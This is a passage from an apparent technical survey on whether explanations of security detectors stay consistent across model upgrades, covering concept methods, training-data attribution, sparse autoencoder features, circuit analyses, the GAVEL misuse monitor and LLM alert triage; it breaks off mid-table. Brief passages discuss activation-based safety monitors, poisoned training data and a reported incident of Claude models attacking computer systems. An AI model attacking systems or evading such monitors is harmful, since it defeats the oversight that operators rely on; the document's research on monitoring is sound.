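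Concepts could provide a common vocabulary for old and new detectors, even if the detectors use different features. But the links between a detector's internals and the concepts are specific to that detector, so Agua has to learn them again after every upgrade. Patel and colleagues did not test whether two versions of the attack detector get the same explanations. Agua also can't explain decision trees or boosted ensembles, because it needs a neural network's internal representation.

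A fixed list of concepts can make explanations look more stable than they should. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst point out in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua assumes its concepts cover all of a model's reasoning but offers no way to check this. If a larger detector learned to use a new sign of attack that none of the ten concepts describes, Agua could only express it through those ten. The explanation might then stay the same even though the detector's reasoning had changed.

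### Measuring both methods across upgrades

It is not yet known whether retrained XSEC detectors learn equivalent masks. To get a baseline for how much explanations vary from retraining alone, a tester could train ten copies on the PDF data that differ only in seed and compare the features they select for the same malicious files. The tester could then train ten more copies with a much wider encoder but the same number of prototypes, and compare their explanations with those of the first ten. The comparison has to use the selected features, because the order of the prototypes is arbitrary and embeddings differ between encoders.

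If the baseline were low, a developer could copy the old masks into the larger detector and train only the other parts. Explanations could then differ only in which masks matched best and how closely. But the new detector could not use any feature that all the old masks leave out. To measure how much accuracy is lost by keeping the explanations in the same form, the developer could compare the new detector with one free to learn new masks.

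For Trustee, the main question is whether a tree with a fixed number of branches matches larger detectors less closely. A tester could train one type of detector at several sizes on the same data, with several seeds at each size, and build a ten-branch tree for each. If the trees' fidelity on new data fell steadily as the detectors grew, short trees would be a poorer guide to the larger detectors.

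To check whether the explanation of a particular file had changed, the tester could compare the features that the old and new trees test on the file's path to its verdict, since fidelity alone would not show this. The comparison needs two baselines: trees from repeated runs on one detector, which measure Trustee's own randomness, and trees for detectors that differ only in seed. The test data should also include altered inputs like the tampered VPN sessions, because trees that test different features can all match a detector perfectly on ordinary data.

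## Tracing decisions to training examples

Data attribution explains a verdict by listing the training examples that most raised or lowered the model's loss on the input. Loss measures error, and it rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. If nobody knows a file's true label, an analyst can calculate the loss as if the verdict were correct. For a "malicious" verdict, the list might include three known samples of one malware family as the main support and a mislabelled installer as the main evidence against.

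These explanations use training examples as their vocabulary, which models of any size can share if they learned from the same files. Feature attribution also had a common vocabulary across the three sizes of Llama-2, but agreement was low, and XSEC learns new prototypes for each detector. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports a more direct positive result for data attribution across model sizes, although its language and image models come from outside security.

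### Linear datamodels and their score

A datamodel predicts a model's loss on one input $z$ from the list of examples used in training. In a linear datamodel, each training example $i$ has a fixed weight $\tau(z)_i$, and the predicted loss after training on a subset $D$ is the sum of the weights in that subset:

$$\hat f_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i .$$

An example with a negative weight lowers the loss, so it supports the correct verdict. The weights are the explanation.

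To check the weights, a tester trains the model on many random subsets of the training data and measures the loss each time. The linear datamodeling score, which *TRAK* (2023) introduced, is the Spearman correlation between these losses and the ones predicted from the weights. It is 1 if the weights rank the subsets correctly and about 0 if they do no better than chance.

Suppose a malware detector has three training files. File A belongs to the same family as the new malicious file, B belongs to a related family, and C is malware that someone labelled benign by mistake. A small version of the detector gives them weights of −0.3, −0.5 and 0.4. The tester then trains the large version on each pair of files.

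| Training files | Loss predicted from the small detector | Actual loss of the large detector |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The predicted order is right except that the last two pairs trade places, so the score is 0.5. Negative predictions don't lower the score because only the order counts.

*Datamodels* (2022) estimates the weights by training many models on random subsets of the training data and fitting a linear regression to their outputs. LIME fits the same kind of regression to a model's outputs on altered inputs. Some of those inputs may be impossible, whereas a company could train on any subset of its data.

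TRAK avoids most of this retraining. It treats a trained network as roughly linear in its parameters and calculates the gradient of the output with respect to those parameters, for the new input and for every training example. A random projection then shrinks each gradient to a few thousand numbers. If $\phi(z)$ is the shrunken gradient for the input and the rows of $\Phi$ are those for the training examples, the version used by Khaddaj and colleagues gives all the scores at once:

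$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top .$$

A training example scores highly if adjusting the parameters to fit that example would also change the output for the new input. The middle term reduces the effect of directions that many training examples share. The method averages the scores over several trained copies of the network.

### Language models trained on ten kinds of text

Khaddaj and colleagues first tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models in the same way. They trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten kinds of data. Some were collections such as Wikipedia articles or books, and others were web texts that an algorithm had picked to help or hurt performance on certain tasks. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' average losses with the large models' losses across the ten kinds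 of data.

The losses of a model with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of the largest model, which took 175 times as much computation to train. When the difference in computation was 370 times, the correlation stayed high on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. Some small models' losses correlated well with the large model's even on tasks where the small models did no better than guessing, probably because a model's loss can improve before its answers do.

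These correlations are weak evidence about explanations. The ten kinds of data are so different that a model of any size trained on software documentation would probably do badly on stories. An analyst, however, needs to know which few of thousands of similar files affected a single verdict.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses on individual test items. The correlations were high for most items in HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, but often lower in SQuAD. They measured correlation with R², which would also be high if one model's loss fell whenever the other's rose. With ten training sets, even unrelated losses would have an average R² of 0.11.

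The experiment also can't separate the effects of model size and data volume, because the smallest model had roughly a twentieth of the largest model's parameters and trained on roughly a twentieth as much text.

In another experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues calculated attributions on models with 125 million to 760 million parameters and used these attributions to choose training text for the largest model. The chosen text always worked better than random text, but the benefit began to shrink when the smaller model used about a quarter of the large model's training computation. Attributions may therefore be more sensitive to model size than average losses are.

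### Image networks of different widths

The image experiments provide a cleaner test because the training set stayed the same. Khaddaj and colleagues trained versions of the image network ResNet-18 on the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, varying only the width of its layers. The widest had 181 million parameters, about 750 times as many as the narrowest, although they describe the gap as 1,000 times. They trained eight copies at each width and tested how well the attributions from each width predicted the losses of the widest network after retraining.

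Attributions from the widest network scored 0.21. This is a baseline for retraining, because it measures how well attributions from some copies of the network predict the behaviour of new copies. Attributions from narrower networks scored at least 0.19, which is at most about 10% lower. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the score fell sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the largest.

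This consistency may partly depend on the training method, μP, which adjusts a network's settings to its width so that its outputs converge as the network gets wider. Two versions of a commercial detector may have less in common.

The scores are also low. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the shortfall comes from training randomness, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show. If the score without this noise is $\rho$, the measured score is about

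$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where $R$ is the number of training runs per subset and $\lambda$ is the variance in the output due to the random seed divided by the variance due to the data. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for rank correlation.) Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10 but only 0.19 for a BERT text classifier. If it were 3.43 on ImageNet, with one run per subset, the scores of 0.21 and 0.19 would rise to 0.44 and 0.40 without the noise. Both scores shrink by the same factor, so the comparison between them still holds.

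A bigger problem is that two sets of attributions can score equally well and still disagree. In the three-file example, suppose the large detector's weights are −0.6 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.2 for C. They also score 0.5. But in the small detector's explanation, file B is the strongest support for the verdict, while in the large detector's it is evidence against the verdict. The rank correlation between the two sets of weights is −0.5. More generally, if two sets of predictions have correlations of 0.19 and 0.21 with the actual losses, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.92 to almost 1.

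Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between attributions from models of different widths, a measure close to cross-scale agreement as defined earlier. They present the correlations only as a heatmap and don't discuss the values. They also show several pictures for which the most helpful and most harmful training images overlap heavily across widths.

Their most direct test of single decisions used four CIFAR-10 pictures. They removed different parts of the training data, such as the images most similar to one of the pictures, and retrained two networks, one with 64 times as many parameters as the other. The margins by which the two networks favoured the correct class rose and fell together. This supports the idea that the same data matter at both sizes, but four pictures are too few to show how often it holds.

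### Different designs and much larger models

Changing a network's design in an upgrade can affect the attributions more than changing its size. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculated attributions on various networks and tested how well those attributions predicted the behaviour of one ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs.

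| Source of the attributions | Parameters relative to the target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9-Small | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

TinyResNet did twice as well as ResNet-18, despite having far fewer parameters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a similar design matters more than a similar size, though size still had some effect. For a six-layer music model, attributions from a nine-layer version scored 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the model's own.

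They also trained some of the substitute networks to imitate the target's outputs. The outputs became more alike, but the scores hardly changed. A company that trains its new detector to copy the old one's outputs therefore can't assume that the attributions will match.

Some attributions barely depend on what a model has learned from the data. For the language model GPT-2, attributions calculated before fine-tuning scored 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 for those calculated afterwards. Even attributions from networks with random weights predicted retraining better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such attributions to save computation. In a test of scale independence, however, two models' attributions could agree simply because some training examples resemble the input. Data attribution therefore needs the same random-weights control as feature attribution.

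Attributions can also change when a larger model learns in a different way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traced an AI assistant's answer to training texts. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts typically shared only a few words with the question and answer, while for one with 52 billion they were about the same subject. If the larger model did learn from different texts, its explanation should differ from the smaller model's.

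### When the training set grows

Explanations that list training files are directly comparable between two detectors only if both were trained on the same files. When a company adds a year of new malware to the training set, the new detector's explanations may list files that the old detector was not trained on. A tester can limit the comparison to files in both training sets, but a newly added close relative of the suspicious file may rightly replace an older one at the top of the list.

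The order of the old examples can change too. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much one example reduces a model's overall error when added to a random training set of size $k$. The average reduction was close to

$$\psi_k(z) \approx \frac{c(z)}{k^{\alpha(z)}},$$

where both $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the example. The most common values of $\alpha$ were between 1 and 1.5. Suppose one file has $c = 20$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, and another has $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The first is twice as valuable as the second in a training set of 100 files but only a fifth as valuable in a set of 10,000.

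Covert and colleagues found such reversals in practice. On CIFAR-10, they used the formula to choose 20 images for a training set of 100, which raised accuracy by 3.28 percentage points, compared with 2.01 for random images. When they added images chosen for the smaller set to a set of 1,000, accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, about the same as for random images. Images chosen for the larger set raised it by 0.17 points. The study covers overall error in small models, so it doesn't show how quickly explanations of single decisions change.

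Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because each may get very little weight even though together they decide the model's answer. *Datamodels* gives the example of a picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the training set contains many similar pictures, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Malware collections often contain many variants of one family, and adding more variants could push each one's weight towards zero.

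An explanation could list families instead of files, which would keep it short and make it less sensitive to new variants. But adding up the weights of a family's files may not give the family's effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that sums of individual scores can lose information about the joint effects of examples. For example, if either of two files is enough to produce a verdict, removing one has no effect, but removing both reverses the verdict. The most reliable check is to remove the whole family and retrain.

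Larger training sets also make influential examples harder to find. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) tested whether a method called TRAK could find sentences stating a fact that a language model had to complete. The retrieval score is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. An improved method scored 0.365 on the larger set. Storing the gradients needed to search 365 million passages took 87 terabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) has since cut storage by a factor of up to 20 compared with an earlier method, in tests with up to 3.8 million examples and models of up to 70 billion parameters.

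### Uses for a malware analyst

A list of influential training files could help an analyst in ways that a list of features can't. If the files belong to a known family, the analyst can look up how that family behaves and compare it with the new file. If one of the training files is mislabeled, the analyst can correct the label before the next update.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that traces the verdicts of a malware or intrusion detector to individual training files. Older work shows that such tracing is practical for finding wrong labels. *Influence Sketching* (2016) ranked a malware classifier's training files by their influence on the model. The classifier's verdict differed from the label for 0.59% of the influential files and 0.19% of the others. Analysts examined the ten most influential mismatched files, all labelled harmless but classified as malicious, and several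 appeared to be newly discovered malware.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) describes a similar test on a spam filter. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of its 4,147 training emails. Repairing the data took less work when they checked the most influential emails first than when they checked emails at random or started with those that had the highest loss.

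Many malware detectors use boosted decision trees, which lack the parameter gradients that TRAK needs. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) provides alternatives to TRAK for these models.

Deliberately poisoned training data are harder to find than accidental errors. In an image experiment from *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), influence functions, a method related to TRAK, ranked only 2 of 20 poisoned examples among the top 190. Removing just one poisoned example and retraining often had little effect too, probably because the others remained. Attackers may also try to manipulate the scores used to rank examples. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that research has rarely considered this threat. An analyst therefore can't rule out poisoning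 just because no suspicious files rank near the top.

The datamodeling score measures predictions about retrained models, but an analyst also needs to know why the deployed detector reached its verdict. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates the exact influence function for a single trained model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that this approach fixes the initial weights and the data order, so that only changes in the data affect the result. Networks of different sizes can't have the same initial weights, so comparing them would still require several training runs at each size.

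Data attribution can't show which part of a file mattered. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined malware classifiers trained on different mixtures of ordinary and packed programs. Packing compresses a program and hides much of its content. When all the malware was packed and all the harmless software was not, the classifier's most prominent feature was a text string, "QQSV", that was common in the harmless programs and mostly missing from the malware. If data attribution traced a verdict on a packed file to packed malware, the analyst would not know whether the file behaved like the malware or was only packed like it. Data attribution could also list the same training files for two detectors that rely on different features of those files, so a tester would need to compare feature attributions as well.

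## Internal features and circuits in language models used for security

When a language model looks for vulnerable code or triages alerts, researchers can explain its verdict by examining what happens inside the network. They identify which parts were active, work out what those parts respond to, and remove them to see whether the verdict changes. Feature attribution can point to a line of code, but an internal explanation might show that the model looked for a length check and didn't find one. Researchers have tested internal explanations on vulnerable code, Java bugs and the misuse of chatbots. The direct comparisons of circuits across model sizes and the studies of feature consistency come from outside security.

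### Features and circuits

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

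A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,a_i .$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $a_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. If a feature is strongest where code joins strings, they might call it "string concatenation".

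A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that carries out a task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tests proposed circuits with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit is faithful.

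More than one circuit can pass this test. Suppose a model flags a function if either of two heads detects a missing length check, and both heads detect it. A circuit with either head alone is faithful. Removing just one head from the model doesn't change the output, so testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. A search could return the first head for a small model and the second for a large one, even if each model contains both heads.

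### A circuit analysis of vulnerable code

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, analysed how Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, classifies C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They used 236 functions of each kind and did not fine-tune the model. To find important attention heads, they gave each head $h$ the score

$$I_h = (\bar m_{\text{vul}} - \bar m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar H_{\text{safe}} - \bar H_{\text{vul}}),$$

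where $\bar m$ is the head's average maximum attention to a single token and $\bar H$ is its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its attention. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe code. They also looked for neurons that were more active on vulnerable code, and used a tool called Circuit Tracer to follow the path from input to verdict.

The five top-ranked heads all had negative scores, between −0.41 and −0.49. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads are "safety detectors", which respond to features such as boundary checks, and that the model labels code vulnerable when they detect nothing. If so, LIME and SHAP would have the same difficulty with "vulnerable" verdicts as with "benign" verdicts on malware.

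They then disabled parts of the model and retested it on functions it had classified correctly. They replaced the activations of whole layers with their average values and set the output of neurons and heads to zero.

| Part disabled | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
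| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These parts clearly affect the verdicts, but the results don't fit the safety-detector explanation well. Head 2 in layer 0 is one of the five supposed safety detectors. If its inactivity made the model call code vulnerable, disabling it should have caused many false alarms on safe code. Instead, the model still classified 95% of the safe functions correctly but stopped recognising 38.5% of the vulnerable ones.

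The result for layer 11 is also ambiguous. If the damaged model still answered "vulnerable" or "safe" every time, it flagged 35% of the safe functions but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. But it may often have failed to give a usable answer, in which case the layer could be needed to answer at all, rather than specifically to recognise vulnerabilities.

Function length could explain some of the negative scores. When a head spreads its attention evenly, doubling the number of tokens raises its entropy by 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the vulnerable functions were twice as long as the safe ones, this alone would lower a head's score by about 0.35. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of functions in each group but don't mention matching their lengths.

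The percentages in the table are consistent with a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If these were all the functions the intact model classified correctly, it recognised only 35% of all the vulnerable functions. The circuit would then explain only a minority of cases, the easy ones, and a larger model that caught more vulnerabilities might need other components to detect the additional ones.

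Al Atiiq and colleagues also report that detection uses only 16.1% of the model's capacity. That figure comes from a single buffer overflow, for which 1,597 of the 9,944 components they examined were active. The active components probably differ between types of vulnerability, since concurrency bugs produced 70% more activity than memory errors. However, the data included only nine concurrency bugs.

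The study covers only Gemma-2-2b and leaves comparisons with other models to future work, so it can't show whether a larger model uses the same mechanism. Its labels would also be hard to apply to other models because they identify heads by position. The top-ranked head is "Head 2 in layer 5", and the head in that position in another model may do something unrelated. A comparison would have to describe heads by what they do.

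### Similar algorithms in models of different sizes

Tigges and colleagues made this kind of comparison outside security. They searched for circuits in language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using copies saved throughout training. They studied four simple tasks, including the sentence about John and Mary and choosing a year later than a given one. For each task and saved copy, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

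Researchers compared models by scoring each head on how strongly it showed a known behaviour. "Name-mover" heads, for example, attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. These heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. On the John and Mary task, individual heads later changed roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same as training continued to 300 billion tokens. The algorithm also tended to be similar in small and large models.

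This is some of the best evidence for scale-independent explanations because it covers both model size and data volume. However, it applies to the description of the algorithm, not the list of components. "The model copies the name that appears only once" could still be true after an upgrade that makes "head 6 in layer 8 copies the name" false.

Even a component's role can change between model families. "Copy suppression" heads reduce the probability of words that have already appeared. The original analysis, which studied another model, found that these heads hurt performance on the John and Mary task by suppressing the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name.

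Circuits also grow with the model, which makes them harder to read. A network with 100 components has up to 4,950 pairwise connections, and one with 1,000 has up to 499,500. A circuit that used 5% of these connections would grow from about 250 connections to about 25,000. An analyst would need a summary of the larger circuit, and someone would have to check that the summary was accurate.

The tasks were easy enough that all but the smallest model eventually performed about equally well. Finding vulnerabilities is much harder, and a larger model may succeed with a method that a smaller one never learned. Tigges and colleagues tested the performance of models with up to 12 billion parameters, but left the two largest out of the circuit search because searching them would have taken too much computation.

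### Autoencoder features for Java bugs

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features can separate buggy Java functions from corrected ones (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*). They used existing autoencoders for the language models GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma 2B, without fine-tuning either model. They measured how much each feature's strength differed between the buggy and corrected versions of the same function, kept those that differed most, and trained a random forest on them.

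The table gives the best F1 scores they highlight for each dataset.

| Dataset | Bugs | Language model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Gemma 2B | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 |
| HumanEval | 162 | Gemma 2B | 0.67 |

Each dataset contains equal numbers of buggy and corrected functions, so a classifier that labeled every function buggy would match the reported score of 0.67. The score of 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions, a fifth of the GitBug-Java data, so a few different predictions would change it noticeably.

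Many of the bugs are also ordinary programming errors, such as a function that adds an unnecessary slash to a database address. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about security.

Melo and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 and Gemma represent the same bug with similar features. They show a GPT-2 feature that responds to joining parts of a web address and a Gemma feature that responds to conditional logic, but these examples use different pieces of code. The two autoencoders have separate dictionaries of 24,576 and 16,384 features, so feature 1987 in one has no connection to feature 1987 in the other.

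Autoencoders can reportedly produce features that seem just as interpretable from a language model with random weights as from a trained one. A readable name therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, so the random-weights control is needed here too.

### Whether two autoencoders find the same features

Features can differ even when the language model stays the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which standard autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared as little as 30% of their features. They argue that researchers should routinely measure this consistency, and propose a metric called PW-MCC. It pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

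$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos\bigl(a_i, a'_{\sigma(i)}\bigr)\bigr| .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a one-to-one pairing of the $n$ features, and the cosine measures how closely two directions align. If the best pairing of two three-feature dictionaries has similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55, the score is 0.80.

Song and colleagues obtained a consistency score of about 0.80 with TopK autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. They trained the autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. Random directions would score only about 0.15, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so autoencoders tuned for other purposes may score lower.

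Common features were more consistent than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

This could be a problem for security because signs of an attack are probably rare in the general text used to train most autoencoders. Training on code or security logs would provide more examples of these signs and might make the features that represent them more consistent.

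Song and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and rate the similarity of the paired descriptions from 1 to 10. Feature pairs with similarity scores above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. About 83% of all pairs scored above 0.58. If an explanation listed three features and each independently had an 83% chance of a close match, all three would have close matches about 58% of the time.

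Dictionary size also affects how closely the features from different training runs match. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. When the dictionary was twice as large as necessary, the learned features matched the true ones well (0.95), but two training runs matched each other less closely (0.77), because the extra space allowed different, equally good versions of the same feature. A company that trains a larger autoencoder for a larger language model could therefore see the features change solely because the dictionary is larger.

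All these scores compare autoencoders trained on the same language model, so they measure repeatability, not agreement across scales. PW-MCC can't directly compare language models whose activation vectors differ in length, because cosine similarity requires vectors of equal length. A tester could instead run the same code through both models and pair the features that activate on the same tokens.

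Researchers disagree about how far better training can solve the problem of inconsistency. Song and colleagues give conditions under which two TopK autoencoders must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. The conditions include reconstructing the activations perfectly, which real autoencoders don't do. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that inconsistency is built into the usual training objective, because it is applied to one layer at a time and doesn't account for how the activations change between layers.

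Dhor and Chen propose describing those changes with a matrix and using its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that doesn't depend on the coordinates used. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error in estimating the eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ samples, so four times as many samples halve it. The eigenvalues identify a model reliably, but an analyst can't tell from them what the model is doing. Their test for whether two models share the same structure also classified two copies of one design, trained with different seeds, as distinct. The eigenvalues would therefore be a poor basis for explanations that must still hold after retraining.

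### Shared rules with separate detectors

Another approach is to choose named concepts first and then train each model's detectors to recognise them. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) does this to detect misuse of language models, such as writing phishing emails or running romance scams. It defines 23 "cognitive elements", including "create content", "threaten" and "personal information", and combines them into rules. The phishing rule applies when the model is creating content and at least one of these elements is also present: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide something, or personal information.

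GAVEL is set up for a language model as follows:

1. For each element, the developers collect a few hundred example sentences.
2. They ask the language model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, and record the outputs of its attention heads in selected layers.
3. They train a small neural network to recognise the elements from these recordings.
4. During a conversation, this network estimates which elements are present at each token. If the elements in a rule have all appeared, GAVEL raises an alarm and shows the rule and the tokens that triggered it.

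The design separates what different language models can share from what each one needs for itself.

| Part | Reusable for another language model? |
|---|---|
| Names and definitions of elements | Yes |
| Example sentences | Yes |
| Rules | Yes |
| Recorded activations | No |
| Selected layers | Needs checking |
| Network that recognises the elements | No |
| Detection thresholds | No |

Rozenfeld and colleagues applied the same sentences and rules to Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B. They report that GAVEL protected all four against the same kinds of misuse, although smaller or weaker models sometimes had noisier activations. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on misuse and on harmless conversations) was 0.96 across nine kinds of misuse, compared with 0.92 for a classifier trained directly on the misuse categories.

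The false alarm rate was close to zero on harmless conversations written to resemble each kind of misuse, but it was 8.8%, or 880 in 10,000, on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. GPT-4.1 generated both the training sentences and the misuse conversations, so performance on real attacks may also differ.

The choice of internal signal strongly affects the results. When Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the network on MLP activations instead of attention outputs, with the same names and rules, detection of racist content on Mistral-7B fell from 100% to 31%. A company that moves GAVEL to a new language model therefore has to test its detectors again.

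The rules make GAVEL's alarms easier to explain, but they don't guarantee that the explanation stays the same when the language model changes. Suppose an old and a new model write the same phishing email. The old model's detectors find "create content" and "click", while the new model's find "create content" and "personal information". Both sets of elements trigger the phishing rule, but their Jaccard similarity is only 1/3. The comparison of four language models reports accuracy but not whether the detectors found the same elements. It also doesn't include a baseline from retraining the detectors with different seeds.

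As with Agua's concepts, a fixed list of elements can hide a change in what a model is doing. Developers can add elements and rules, but only after someone notices they are missing. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) described GAVEL as still a research project in July 2026, when its developers were due to present it at the Black Hat security conference.

### What AI companies now consider practical

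Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

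Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written explanations are less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that tools for translating internal activity into text are proving workable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Anthropic also uses these methods to investigate incidents, such as Claude models attacking real computer systems. Such an investigation concerns one version of a model, so it can be useful even if the explanation would not apply to the next version. When a monitor stays in use through model upgrades, however, operators need its alarms to mean the same thing before and after. A company using GAVEL could check this by replaying stored conversations through the old and new language models and comparing which elements appear at each token.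 If each model wrote its own replies instead, the elements could differ just because the words did.

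## Written reasons from language models that triage alerts

Internal features and circuits belong to one network, and finding them requires access to its activations. Written reasons avoid both problems because a language model of any size can produce a few sentences about an alert, and any analyst can read them. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) justifies using language models in security operations centres on the grounds that an analyst can inspect the stated reason and overrule the verdict. Prose also gives old and new models a common vocabulary. But two models that write similar sentences may have reached their verdicts in different ways.

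### From an alert to a verdict and a reason

Canale tested language models on alerts from a simulated company with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. Earlier stages of the system combine weak warning signs into alerts. For each alert, the language model receives a risk score, up to 25 log events with identifiers, and background such as an employee's role and usual working hours. It returns four things, in this order:

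1. a verdict: malicious, benign or needs review
2. a confidence between 0 and 1
3. the identifiers of the events it relied on
4. a summary of at most two sentences

A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert, so no analyst sees it.

The order of the verdict and summary matters because a language model writes one token at a time, so a summary written after the verdict can't have influenced it. The verdict came from processing inside the network or from text the model wrote earlier, which the analyst may never see.

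### Results of the triage experiments

Canale compared two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more capable Gemini 4, on 114 alerts. For 59 of them, the model's input included at least one event from an attack. The earlier stages had detected 39 separate attacks.

| Triage | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed (of 59) | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
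| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also kept 31% to 44% of the detected attacks from reaching analysts. One model closed 31 of the 59 attack alerts and the other closed 21, so they gave different verdicts on at least 10.

Neither flash-lite nor Gemini 4 cited an event missing from its input. On real attacks, 56% of the events that flash-lite cited belonged to the attack, compared with 68% for Gemini 4. In a repeated run, flash-lite gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including 55 from the warm-up period. Gemini 4 did not always repeat its verdicts. Canale did not measure whether the summaries were accurate or stayed the same between runs.

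Another experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 186 attack alerts and 159 false alarms. Canale fine-tuned it on labelled alerts, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and citations of the attack's own events.

| Model | Attack alerts closed | False alarms closed | Cited events that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 84.4% | 98.7% | 46% |
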